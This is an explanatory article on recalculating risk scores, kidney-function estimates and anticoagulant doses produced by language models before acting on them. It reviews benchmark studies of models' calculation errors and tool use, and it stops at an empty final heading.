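# Checking risk scores and dose adjustments produced by language models before acting on them

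## Clinical calculators, language models and the reason to check first

A clinical calculator is a fixed rule or equation that turns patient data into a score, an estimate or a dose. Clinicians use calculators to judge a patient's risk of stroke, estimate how fast the kidneys clear a drug, and decide which patient in an emergency department a doctor should see first. They have long done the calculations by hand or entered the values into a website or phone app. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce the same kinds of numbers in response to a question in ordinary language. A wrong number can look exactly like a right one, so clinicians need to recalculate every number from a model before acting on it. "Verify, then trust" describes this practice but is not the name of an established standard.

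A hypothetical 78-year-old man has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that allows clots to form in the heart and travel to the brain. He weighs 62 kg, and his blood creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, is 1.1 mg/dL (97 µmol/L). His blood pressure is 138/80 on hypertension tablets, and he also takes ibuprofen. His doctor pastes these details into a chatbot and asks whether he needs an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, and at what dose. Within seconds, the chatbot returns a stroke score, a bleeding score, an estimate of kidney function and a dose in milligrams.

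An error in any of these numbers could harm the man, and the wording of the reply may not reveal it. If the stroke score is too low, he may go without an anticoagulant and have a stroke that the drug might have prevented. If the bleeding score leaves out the ibuprofen, which promotes bleeding, it may not occur to anyone to stop it. Overestimating his kidney function can lead to a dose that builds up in his blood, and underestimating it can lead to a dose too weak to protect him.

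### Points scores, equations and triage rules

A points score adds up whole points for features the patient has. CHA2DS2-VASc, the usual stroke score in atrial fibrillation, gives points for heart failure, hypertension, age, diabetes, previous stroke, vascular disease and female sex. The HEART score, for patients with chest pain, works the same way with the patient's history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases). The addition is trivial, but deciding whether a feature is present can be much harder. For example, "history" in the HEART score is a matter of judgment, so two careful doctors may score it differently.

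An equation gives a value on a continuous scale. The Cockcroft-Gault equation uses age, weight, sex and creatinine to calculate creatinine clearance, an estimate of kidney function in mL/min that doctors and pharmacists use for drug dosing. Laboratories usually report the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) instead, in mL/min/1.73 m², mostly calculated with the CKD-EPI equation. The two figures are often close enough that people can mistake one for the other.

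A triage rule sorts patients into categories of urgency or need, often through a sequence of questions. The Emergency Severity Index, for example, sorts emergency patients into five levels, and its first question is whether the patient needs an immediate life-saving intervention. One wrong answer in a triage rule can send the patient down a different branch, whereas a mistake in a points score moves the result by at least one whole point and a mistake in an equation can be of any size.

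### Two meanings of "validated"

People use "validated" in two senses when they describe a calculator. They may mean that researchers have tested the formula on patients, preferably not the ones they used to build it, and found that its predictions matched what happened. Or they may mean that somebody has checked the software against the published formula and found that it gives the same results. Software can reproduce a poor formula exactly or contain a programming error in an excellent one, so for the purpose of checking, a calculator is validated only if it meets both conditions.

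A formula that has performed well in patients can still be implemented incorrectly in software. *AgentMD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn the abstracts of medical papers into 2,164 executable calculators. Human reviewers examined 100 of them and judged the computing logic correct 87.6% of the time. When they recomputed 500 test cases by hand, the software agreed in 91.6%. Agreement fell to 84.0% on another 100 cases, which the researchers wrote for ten of the calculators and which deliberately included patients whose values lay close to a decision boundary. Abstracts often omit details, so these figures are weak evidence about the accuracy of a well-maintained calculator website.

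In the same work, Jin and colleagues looked for online versions of clinical calculators on MDCalc, a large calculator website, and on the first page of Google results. They found one for 68% of the 25 most cited calculators, but for only 4% of a random sample of 50 others. A doctor can recheck a common stroke score or a creatinine clearance in plenty of places, but may have only the original paper to check an obscure prognostic score against.

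### From the record to the decision

A calculation in practice has five steps:

1. Choose the calculator that fits the patient and the decision.
2. Extract the inputs: find the right values in the record, with the right date, unit and definition.
3. Apply the right version of the formula.
4. Compute the result.
5. Turn the result into an action.

Researchers who test language models tend to divide the work into fewer steps. Jin and colleagues graded selection, computation and interpretation. In *MedMCP-Calc*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe real use as gathering data from the electronic record, selecting a calculator to suit the situation and computing in several stages. They object that existing tests cover only single-step calculation. The five-step division is useful because a mistake can enter at any step, and correct work afterwards does not remove it.

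The choice of calculator can go wrong for the 78-year-old before any arithmetic begins. His laboratory report probably shows an eGFR, while the dosing instructions for several anticoagulants refer to creatinine clearance. A calculator may also not apply to the patient at all. When physicians reviewed 80 pairings of patient and calculator that AgentMD had produced from emergency department notes, they marked 10.6% as ineligible. (The reviewers saw only the patients whom the system had ranked at highest risk, so the share among ordinary patients could be different.)

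Extracting the inputs depends mostly on how each score defines them. The man has a diagnosis of hypertension, but his blood pressure today is 138/80. Some scores count the diagnosis, while others count only uncontrolled pressure. The medication list may also omit ibuprofen if he bought it without a prescription. Missing values are a particular hazard because the software has to handle them somehow. In the emergency department notes, the HEART score and the Canadian C-Spine Rule, which guides imaging after a neck injury, performed worst of 16 calculators. Jin and colleagues traced this to wrong assumptions about missing values.

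The version of a formula is worth checking separately because a formula can keep its name after it is revised. CKD-EPI has a 2009 and a 2021 creatinine equation, which give different results for the same patient, so the reader can't tell which one was used from a reply that mentions only "CKD-EPI". The Cockcroft-Gault equation stays the same, but its result depends on whether the user enters actual or ideal body weight.

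Calculation errors include using the wrong unit. If someone enters a creatinine of 97 micromoles per liter in a field that expects milligrams per deciliter, the calculated kidney function will be so low that almost any clinician will notice. A creatinine value from last year, in the right unit, is harder to catch because it gives a believable result. Even when the result is correct, someone still has to apply the right cutoff from the guideline or drug label, and a model can give the correct clearance followed by the wrong dose.

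### Action thresholds

An action threshold is the value at which a score or estimate changes the patient's care. The US prescribing information for rivaroxaban, a common anticoagulant, sets one at a creatinine clearance of 50 mL/min. In atrial fibrillation, the daily dose is 20 mg above that value and 15 mg at or below it. If a patient's true clearance is 48 mL/min and a model returns 52, the error of 4 mL/min leads to a dose of 20 mg instead of 15 mg. If the true clearance is 90 and the model returns 70, the error is five times as large, but the dose is still 20 mg.

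Points scores behave similarly. Guidelines generally recommend an anticoagulant for a man with atrial fibrillation and a CHA2DS2-VASc score of 2 or more. Scoring him 6 instead of 5 does not change the recommendation, but scoring him 1 instead of 2 may mean he is not given the drug. A model's average error is therefore a poor guide to its safety. Safety depends on how often errors move a patient across a threshold, which depends as much on how close patients' scores are to it as on the model.

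Thresholds depend on the decision, so the same number can be safe for one purpose and not for another. An error that changes clearance from 90 to 100 mL/min doesn't affect the decision about rivaroxaban. It does matter for edoxaban, another anticoagulant, because the US label advises against using edoxaban in atrial fibrillation when clearance is above 95. The dose rule for a third drug, apixaban, has cutoffs for the inputs themselves, at 80 years of age and 60 kg of weight. The man in the example is two years and two kilograms away from them, so an old weight in his record could matter more than an error in the second decimal place of his creatinine.

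### Three ways to set up the model

How much a reader should worry about each step depends on what computed the number. A standalone model recalls the formula and does the arithmetic without code or a calculator. It generates the result as text, just as it generates the surrounding sentence, and models that work this way make calculation errors often enough to matter.

A tool-using model passes the values to a calculator or to code, which computes the result. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) explains that the model writes a structured request, and a separate program runs it and adds the answer to the text from which the model continues. Ahn's rule is that "validated tools should compute, whereas language models should route, explain, and contextualize." Calculator websites suit this badly because they are designed for people,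 so the developers of OpenMedCalc built a set of calculators for models to call, as they describe in *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math?*

In an extraction pipeline, the model only reads values from the record, and fixed code computes a score that the designers chose in advance.

| Step | Standalone model | Tool-using model | Extraction pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the calculator | Model | Usually the model | Designers, in advance |
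| Extract the inputs | Model, from whatever the user supplies | Model | Model |
| Apply the right version | Model, from memory | Calculator; or the model, if it writes its own code | Fixed code |
| Compute | Model | Calculator or code | Fixed code |
| Turn the result into an action | Model or clinician | Model or clinician | Clinician or a fixed rule |

The model extracts the inputs in every column of the table, so better software for the arithmetic doesn't remove the risk of extraction errors. Many medical chatbots search the literature before they answer and attach references. This search may find the correct formula, but if no code runs, the model still does the arithmetic itself. A citation beside a score therefore shows where the formula may have come from, but not whether code calculated the score. Jin and colleagues criticize an earlier system, Almanac, for retrieving written descriptions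 of calculators without executing them.

### Where clinicians meet these systems in 2026

Clinicians still use general chatbots more than tools made for clinical use. Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* reports a survey of 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries by Elsevier, a publisher that sells clinical AI. Among those who used AI at work, 56% turned to general tools such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot frequently or always, and 34% to clinical tools, up from 22% a year earlier. In Ruprecht's *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots*, doctors said that many colleagues use chatbots their institutions have not authorized.

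Clinical search tools, which answer medical questions from journals and guidelines, now offer calculations too. OpenEvidence, the most widely used in the United States, advertises support for more than 50 calculators and suggests asking for a CHA2DS2-VASc score. Doctors need to second-guess a dose that hasn't been checked, but Doximity recommends built-in calculators in *Ask* (2026), a release note for its own chat tool, saying they remove "the tab-switching and the second-guessing."

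The same tools are also moving into record systems. Cedars-Sinai (2026), a Los Angeles hospital group, announced in May that it had given its clinicians a version of OpenEvidence that draws on the patient's electronic record. Doctors have less to type, but they may never look at the creatinine value used in the answer. A product linked to the record is not necessarily an extraction pipeline, and outsiders can rarely tell which set-up they have. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes a study that compared two clinical tools with general models. The researchers noted that the makers do not publish the clinical tools' architecture or underlying models.

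The best count of use comes from a study published in *JAMA* in October 2026. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026, and monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of queries. Treatment and management made up 33.1% of physicians' questions. According to Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026), this category includes dose adjustments as well as drug choice, drug safety and complications, so the figure does not count dosing questions alone. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* points out that OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the co-authors.

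Three surveys measure doctors' use of AI more broadly, but none measures how many doctors take a score or a dose from a language model. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of physicians had at least one use of AI in their practice; its headline figure of 81% adds the 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. The most common use, at 39%, was summaries of research and standards of care. In Britain, the Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* found that 28% of 2,108 general practitioners used AI, and that 11% of the whole sample used only tools they had found for themselves. In an earlier British survey from January 2025, *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, about a quarter of the doctors who used these tools did so for treatment options, and 95% reported no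 professional training in them.

### The output as a draft

The practice is to treat a score, an estimate or a dose from a language model as a draft until someone has recalculated it. The recalculation has to be independent of the model's answer, with inputs taken from the record and the formula from a validated calculator. If the doctor copies the model's list of inputs into a website, a misread creatinine goes into both calculations and the two results agree. Typing values by hand can also introduce errors, so a disagreement shows that something is wrong but doesn't show which figure is correct. Results that seem far from an action threshold need checking too, because the only evidence of that distance before the check is the model's own number. The model may give 70 mL/min, well above a threshold of 50, when the patient's true value is 48.

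## How language models get calculations wrong when they work alone

When a model working alone gives a clearance of 70 mL/min for a patient whose true value is 48, it may have gone wrong at any of the five steps, and a reader can't tell which from the answer. To find out, researchers give models patient notes with known answers and read the working in each reply. Most of this research uses the test cases published in *MEDCALC-BENCH* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Each case has a patient note and a question about one number, such as a bleeding score or a creatinine clearance. Language models helped prepare the answer key, and some of the clearest examples of error come from that preparation.

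### Choosing the calculator

Wan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, separately tested whether models can choose the right calculator. They took published case reports in which doctors had used a calculator and cut each one off just before that point. Nine models then had to pick the missing calculator from five options, one of which was always "none of the above". The test had 1,009 questions on 35 calculators. OpenAI's o1 did best, with 75.4% correct. On a subset of 100 questions it scored 66.0%, while two medical trainees averaged 79.5%. The trainees' individual scores were 90% and 69%, so their average is weak evidence about trainees in general. The models all date from 2024 or earlier.

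The test was easier than practice in one respect, because Wan and colleagues never offered two calculators with similar purposes together. A doctor working out a drug dose may have to choose between eGFR and creatinine clearance, and the test did not include that kind of choice.

Among the best models, misreading the case accounted for 49.3% of errors and incorrect information about a calculator for only 7.1%. GPT-4o, for example, could treat a patient's existing SOFA score, which measures organ failure, as a reason not to calculate another, although intensive care doctors repeat the score to follow a patient's course. Some of the marking is debatable. o1 rejected a cardiovascular risk calculator as applicable only to people without existing arterial disease. Wan and colleagues counted this as an error but pointed out that several versions exist online. The best-known version does estimate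 risk only for people without such disease.

When Khandekar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to match patient notes with calculators, it matched one woman with a calculator that did not apply to her. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) describes the case. Her blood glucose was 33 mg/dL, which is dangerously low, but the calculator corrects sodium for high glucose. High glucose draws water into the blood and dilutes the sodium, so the formula adds some back. At 33 mg/dL there is nothing to correct, but the formula still changed her measured sodium of 141 mEq/L to 139.392, a value that would not make anyone suspicious.

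### Reading values from the record

Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, gives an example of a value from the wrong visit. A 51-year-old man who weighed 49 kg had a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient clinic on July 28, 2016. Six days later, in the emergency department, it was 2.0. The question was about his creatinine clearance at the emergency admission, but GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, used the clinic value. The Cockcroft-Gault equation gives very different results for the two:

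- With the clinic value: (140 − 51) × 49 ÷ (72 × 1.0) = 60.6 mL/min
- With the emergency value: (140 − 51) × 49 ÷ (72 × 2.0) = 30.3 mL/min

The two results are on opposite sides of the 50 mL/min threshold for rivaroxaban. When Krohn-Grimberghe asked for the date of the patient's first admission, GLM-4.7 gave the clinic date and added that he went to the emergency department afterwards, so it had not overlooked the later visit.

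The benchmark uses values from the first admission, whereas a doctor prescribing today usually needs the latest ones. A model can't determine which of these the user wants unless the question includes a date. The physicians who worked with Ye and colleagues had the same problem, because many notes covered weeks or months of illness and the questions did not specify whether to score the patient on arrival, at the worst point or at discharge.

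Models also make errors with findings recorded in words rather than numbers. GPT-4 applied the PERC rule, a checklist for ruling out a clot in the lungs, to a 61-year-old man and wrote that his note mentioned no previous clot, although the CT report in the note described new and long-standing clots in both lungs. A model can also find the relevant words but misinterpret them. For instance, treating "trace ascites" (a little fluid in the abdomen) as no ascites lowers a liver score by one point.

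### Recalling the right formula, in the right version

Khandekar and colleagues sorted GPT-4's wrong answers by the first mistake in each, once for answers the model gave unaided and once for answers it gave after seeing a worked example for the same calculator.

| First mistake in the answer | Share of all answers, unaided | Share of all answers, with a worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula or scoring rule | 35% | 20% |
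| Wrong value from the note | 19% | 13% |
| Wrong arithmetic | 8% | 16% |
| All wrong answers | 62% | 49% |

Unaided, GPT-4 failed most often because it had the formula or rule wrong. Giving it a worked example reduced those failures, but the share of arithmetic errors doubled, probably because more answers reached the arithmetic without an earlier mistake. Counting only the first mistake in each answer understates errors in later steps. Khandekar and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify the errors, and when they checked 200 of its classifications by hand, 89% were correct.

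In one wrong answer, GPT-4 used the Wells criteria to score a man's risk of a clot in the leg. It judged a brain hemorrhage to be the more likely diagnosis and then added a point. The published rule subtracts two points when another diagnosis is at least as likely as a clot, so this item alone made the score three points too high. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) has a separate category for skipped adjustments, such as the factor of 0.85 for women in the Cockcroft-Gault equation. Leaving out that factor makes a woman's estimated creatinine clearance about 18% too high.

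A model may also recall a real formula that has since changed. Krohn-Grimberghe lists this among the three main causes of error in unaided answers and gives CKD-EPI and MELD, a liver disease score, as examples. Versions can differ greatly. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used to convert methadone doses above 60 mg a day into a morphine equivalent by multiplying them by 12, but it now multiplies them by 4.7. For 80 mg of methadone a day, this lowers the result from 960 mg of morphine to 376 mg. The conversion also becomes unreliable at higher doses, according to the current guideline. Ye and colleagues found that some US states still publish the older factors, so a model could repeat either factor from an official document.

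### Doing the arithmetic

A standalone model generates its result as text, so it can write out a calculation correctly and still give the wrong answer. When GPT-4 calculated a man's LDL cholesterol, it used the right formula and inputs, subtracting his HDL (10 mg/dL) and a fifth of his triglycerides (385 mg/dL) from his total cholesterol (215 mg/dL). The correct result is 128 mg/dL, but GPT-4 gave 142.

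Language models are particularly prone to errors with exponents and logarithms of decimal numbers, and these errors tend to be small. The 2021 CKD-EPI equation multiplies by 0.9938 raised to the power of the patient's age. For an age of 53, GLM-4.7 calculated this term as 0.7246 instead of 0.7192. An error of 0.7% is usually harmless, but it would turn an eGFR of 59.8 into 60.2, and doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease when the eGFR stays below 60.

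Users can tell a model to check its own work for such slips, but this improved GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly. When Wang and colleagues had it criticize and revise its answers for up to five rounds, its accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.8% on points scores and from 43.9% to 44.9% on equations. With Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, arithmetic errors fell from 426 to 101, but formula errors rose from 757 to 818, and cases in which the model calculated without a required value rose from 308 to 716. A model that has recalled the wrong formula will probably use the same formula to check the answer, so the answer and the check will share the error.

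### Giving a number when data are missing

The last step is to turn the result into an action. MedCalc-Bench doesn't test this step, so it provides no evidence on whether models apply the right cutoff or dose once they have a number. It does provide evidence on whether the record contains enough information to calculate a result, which a clinician needs to know before acting.

Ye and colleagues describe a 58-year-old man with diabetes who came to the emergency department with dangerously acidic blood. The task was to calculate his albumin-corrected anion gap, which helps to identify the cause. His sodium, chloride and bicarbonate give an uncorrected gap of 136 − 101 − 5 = 30 mEq/L, which is far above normal. The correction requires a value for albumin, a blood protein, but his note didn't include one. GPT-4, which was preparing the answer key, instead entered the hemoglobin value from the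 note, 17.1 g/dL, as albumin. The formula adds 2.5 for every g/dL of albumin below 4 and subtracts 2.5 for every g/dL above it, so the answer was 30 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75.

The arithmetic is correct, but no patient can have an albumin of 17.1 g/dL. A doctor who relied on the result would mistake a very high gap for a very low one. The model should have given no number and named the missing value.

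When Ye and colleagues recalculated the benchmark's answers, they concluded that 66 of 887 cases (7.4%) had no valid answer because the note lacked information or the calculator did not suit the patient. The original answer key gave a number for all 66, so a model could score on them by guessing but not by correctly declining to answer. However, a model that declines too readily is of little use. Ye and colleagues propose that models refer unusual cases to a person and answer the ordinary ones.

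### How MedCalc-Bench marks an answer

MedCalc-Bench has 1,047 test cases covering 55 calculators that MDCalc lists as popular. Of these calculators, 19 are points scores or similar rules and 36 are equations. Results from rules must match the answer key exactly, as must equation results that are dates, such as a baby's due date. Other equation results can differ from the key by up to 5%.

In 2024, GPT-4 got 50.9% of medical calculations right with a worked example in the prompt, 37.9% when it reasoned without one, and 20.8% when it had to answer immediately. These scores are now out of date, but they show how much accuracy can depend on the type of calculation. With the worked example, GPT-4 was right in 77.5% of physical calculations, such as the corrected QT interval on an electrocardiogram, but in only 33.8% of risk scores and 27.5% of severity scores.

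A tolerance of 5% is too loose for a patient near an action threshold. If the true creatinine clearance is 48 mL/min, an answer as high as 50.4 counts as correct on the benchmark, and that difference is enough to change the rivaroxaban dose. The tolerance is even less suitable for sodium, which varies so little in healthy people that 5% covers much of the normal range.

Wang and colleagues found a sodium case in which the model used the wrong formula but was marked correct. The patient had a measured sodium of 127 mEq/L and a glucose of 527 mg/dL, so this time the correction for high glucose was appropriate. The question specified an equation that adds 0.024 for each mg/dL of glucose above 100, which gives 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.2. The model instead added 0.016 for each mg/dL of the total glucose and got 135.4, which fell within the benchmark's accepted range of 130.4 to 144.1. The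 same formula would be further off at a higher glucose.

Wang and colleagues marked the formula, the extracted values, the arithmetic and the final answer separately, and counted an answer as correct only if it passed all four checks. They also replaced the original 5% tolerance with one that depended on the number of decimal places in the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%, so about three in ten of the answers that had originally passed failed under the new marking.

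Some of that fall may come from the marking, which was done by another language model. On a sample of 46 answers, its verdicts on the extracted values agreed with the experts' 78.3% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 84.8% of the time. It is also unclear how strictly the marking model treated rounding. Wang and colleagues describe a tolerance of 0.005 for answers with two decimal places, but their printed instructions allowed answers rounded to the nearest whole number.

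### Errors in the answer key

All these scores depend on the answer key, and Khandekar and colleagues produced much of it with language models. GPT-3.5 matched notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the values, and ordinary code computed the results. Medical professionals then reviewed the extracted values but missed many errors. Before regrading GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues removed 108 cases that two clinicians had found faulty. The key gave every woman an extra point on the Caprini score, which estimates the risk of blood clots. In several dozen other cases, where the correct answer was negative, the upper and lower limits for an accepted answer were swapped, so no answer could pass.

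Ye and colleagues checked the whole test set using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, with web search and code. The model first reviewed each answer in the key, and the working behind it, five times. It flagged 26.6% of the answers as likely errors in at least four of the five reviews. It then recalculated each case five times from the patient's note without seeing the original answer. The runs agreed closely enough to give a new answer in 887 cases, and in 220 of these the new answer differed from the key by more than 5%. Those 220 cases and the 66 with no valid answer make up 27.3% of the test set.

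Three physicians then recalculated 50 of the cases in dispute. Their results agreed with the new answers in 37 cases and with the original key in 10. Ye and colleagues describe 27% as a minimum because the 160 cases without a new answer probably contain more errors. The true figure could be lower, though, since the physicians' results suggest that some of the disputed answers in the original key were right. Only one physician recalculated each case, and for most points-based scores a difference of one point counted as agreement, so a CHA2DS2-VASc score of 1 would have agreed with a score of 2.

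In February 2026, Ye and colleagues used both keys to mark the answers of four leading models. With the original key, the models scored 65.7%, 69.4%, 62.5% and 67.8%. With the corrected key, they scored 16 to 23 points higher, or between about 79% and 92%. The models had search and code tools, so the results do not show how well a model would do alone. The corrected key may also inflate their scores, because it came largely from a language model with the same tools, and a tested model that misreads a note in the same way is marked correct.

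Training on a faulty answer key can also teach a model to make mistakes. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, one on the original answers and the other on recalculated ones. On the 50 cases the physicians had worked through, the copy trained on the original answers scored 38.4%, compared with 51.9% for the copy trained on the recalculated answers.

### Errors in the calculator code

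Krohn-Grimberghe compared the benchmark's code for all 55 calculators with the published formulas and reported more than 20 errors. He worked alone and relied heavily on language models to review code and search the literature, so the individual findings need checking. Many are easy to check because the correct formula is public.

The 2021 CKD-EPI equation divides creatinine by 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, but the code used 0.7 for men. For the 78-year-old with a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL, this error lowers the eGFR from about 69 to about 51. In the conversion for fentanyl patches, the factor was 0.13 instead of 2.4, so a patch that releases 25 micrograms an hour would count as about 3 mg of morphine a day instead of 60. In a score of long-term illness, patients with liver disease got no points for it because the code misspelled "liver disease". The calculators that clinicians use every day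 can contain similar mistakes.

Some of the other "errors" are questionable. Krohn-Grimberghe counts using MELD-Na as a mistake and replaces it with the newer MELD 3.0, but the two are versions of the same score. The correction to CURB-65, a pneumonia score, looks wrong. The code gave a point for a blood urea nitrogen above 19 mg/dL, and Krohn-Grimberghe raised the cutoff to above 20. The published criterion is a urea above 7 mmol/L, equivalent to a urea nitrogen of about 19.6 mg/dL, so a patient with exactly 20 mg/dL should get the point but loses it under the correction.

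### What low scores say about a model

GPT-4 is an old model, and more than a quarter of the answers in the test's key may be faulty, so its 50.9% does not mean that current models get half of all scores and doses wrong. The version of the test also makes a large difference. Ye and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with code on two releases of MedCalc-Bench. It scored 62.6% on the original and 80.5% on a later release, in which about 70% of the cases and answers were different.

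It can also be hard to tell whether a published score comes from a model working alone. Krohn-Grimberghe tested GLM-4.7 and its predecessor, GLM-4.6V, without giving them the formulas. The older model scored 51.9% and the newer one 36.0%. Both could run code but weren't told to, and Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that the older model did so for some of the answers. Much of such a test measures whether a model has memorized formulas that a doctor would look up.

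GLM-4.7 took the creatinine from the wrong visit and GPT-4 got the LDL subtraction wrong, and these mistakes are solid evidence even if the key is wrong in other cases. The leading models are still not safe to use unchecked. Even with search and code, between 8% and 21% of their answers disagreed with the corrected key. Some of those disagreements must be further faults in the key. The rest are wrong answers, and the scores do not show how many of them would have changed a patient's treatment.

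The test may also be easier than clinical work. Its notes average about 530 words, whereas a hospital record can run to hundreds of pages, with several creatinine values to choose from. The notes for 21 of the 55 calculators came from clinicians or templates. Khandekar and colleagues consider a good score necessary but not sufficient for clinical use. None of these five studies tested a model released after February 2026, so they give no error rate for the newest models.

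## What changes when the model uses a calculator

Several research teams have run the same models with and without a calculator, and their results show how many errors disappear and which remain.

### How a tool call works

A language model produces only text, so other software has to run the calculator. The developer first adds a description of each calculator to the text that the model receives, with its name, its purpose and the inputs it needs. If the doctor of the 78-year-old man with atrial fibrillation then asks for his creatinine clearance, the exchange runs like this:

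1. The model picks the Cockcroft-Gault calculator from the descriptions.
2. It finds the inputs in the man's details and writes a structured request containing the calculator's name and the values: male, age 78, weight 62 kg, creatinine 1.1 mg/dL.
3. A separate program, which Ahn calls a harness, reads the request and passes the values to the calculator.
4. The calculator computes (140 − 78) × 62 ÷ (72 × 1.1) = 48.5 mL/min.
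5. The harness adds this result to the text, and the model continues its reply from there.

The calculator now applies the right version of the formula and computes the result, which are two of the five steps from the record to the decision. The model still chooses the calculator, supplies the inputs and writes any text about the dose. If it enters last year's creatinine of 0.8 mg/dL instead of the current 1.1, the calculator correctly computes 66.7 mL/min from the wrong value, and the man gets 20 mg of rivaroxaban instead of 15 mg.

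A model that has a calculator may not use it. Zhu and colleagues gave 23 models a database of patient records, a web search and a tool for running code. They set 118 tasks in the vague terms a doctor might use, such as asking about a patient's risk without naming a score. Even leading models of late 2025 often didn't use the code tool for calculations. They also had trouble choosing all the calculators a task required and retrieving values from the database over several queries. In 20 fictional cancer cases that Ahn cites, another system used its tools correctly in 56 of the 64 places where it needed them. A doctor can't assume that a calculator ran just because the product has one, and should look for a record of the call if the product shows it.

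Many general chatbots have a code tool but no medical calculators. The model writes a short program and the harness runs it, which prevents arithmetic errors but still relies on the model to supply the formula. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write programs for the 55 calculators in MedCalc-Bench, then ran the programs on inputs known to be correct. The programs gave the right answer in 74.5% of cases when GPT-5.5 wrote them without looking anything up, and in 94.9% when it worked from rules retrieved from the web and could correct each program after trying it on eight solved examples.

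### Tests with ready-made calculators

In *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Goodell, Chu and colleagues compared task-specific calculators with other kinds of help. According to *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math?*, they developed OpenMedCalc, and their 48 calculations ranged from liver transplant scores to stroke risk. Ahn reports that the calculators cut wrong answers from 88% to 16% for an agent based on Meta's LLaMA, and from 64% to 4.8% for one based on GPT. Searching documents or running code without the calculators helped less.

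With the calculators, the LLaMA-based agent was still wrong more than three times as often as the GPT-based one. A calculator gives the same result for the same inputs whichever model calls it, so most of this gap probably comes from which calculator the models chose, what values they entered or how they reported the result. A doctor who knows only that a product "uses validated calculators" therefore can't tell how often it is wrong.

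AgentMD gave GPT-4 a much larger library, the 2,164 calculators that it had built from abstracts. On 350 multiple-choice questions, Jin and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 40.9% to 87.7%. GPT-3.5 with the library scored 54.6%, which was better than GPT-4 without it. The questions were fairly kind to the system because Jin and colleagues based them only on calculators whose logic reviewers had already judged correct. Even so, GPT-4 chose the right calculator only 82.3% of the time. (Some wrong choices must still have led to the right option.)

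AgentMD did less well on the emergency department notes. Where the calculator suited the patient at least partly, physicians judged 52.3% of the calculations correct and 28.5% partly correct. The error rate among ordinary patients could well be lower, because the physicians reviewed the highest-risk cases, and a mistake that inflates a patient's score makes that patient more likely to be among them.

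### Putting the formula in the prompt

Krohn-Grimberghe tried a simpler form of help called open-book prompting, which means pasting the formula, the scoring rules and the definitions of the inputs into the prompt. On the 1,100 test cases of a corrected version of MedCalc-Bench, this raised GLM-4.6V's accuracy from 51.9% to 81.5%. GLM-4.7 improved more, from 36.0% to 85.5%, though on a sample of only 275 cases.

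The size of the gain is uncertain because GLM-4.6V may already have used code for some of its unaided answers. Its starting score is not unusual, however. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models, many of them small, and they averaged 43.9% on MedCalc-Bench without tools. As expected, GLM-4.6V made almost no formula errors once it was given the formula, and most of its remaining mistakes were in reading values and in arithmetic.

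Krohn-Grimberghe then tried to reduce the reading errors with a longer prompt, instructing the model to list the patient's visits in order and take values from the first emergency visit or hospital admission. For the 51-year-old man whose creatinine had doubled within six days, this produced the correct clearance of 30.3 mL/min. Over the whole test, the longer prompt made little difference, raising GLM-4.6V's score by half a percentage point and lowering GLM-4.7's by one and a half.

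Krohn-Grimberghe also put the ceiling for this kind of test at 94.7% to 97.4%, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Thinking. No model achieved either score. The estimate combines the results of two models:

- GLM-4.6V, with the formula and the longer prompt, answered 902 of the 1,100 cases correctly.
- GPT-5.2-Thinking, with search and other tools, attempted only the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V had got wrong, and answered 140 correctly.
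- Adding the two gives 1,042 correct answers, or 94.7%.
- Of the last 58 cases, Krohn-Grimberghe blamed 19 on the answer key or the marking and considered 10 ambiguous. Counting all 29 as correct gives 1,071, or 97.4%.

The sum assumes that GPT-5.2-Thinking would also have solved all 902 cases it never saw. That is plausible for most of them, since it is the stronger model, but if it had failed on 5% of them, the lower figure would drop to 90.6%. The higher figure also depends on a review of the 58 cases, and that review drew on GPT-5.2-Thinking's assessment of its own answers. The estimate suggests that strong models with the formula and tools rarely fail on short notes, but it does not measure any single model's accuracy.

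### A test on real hospital documents

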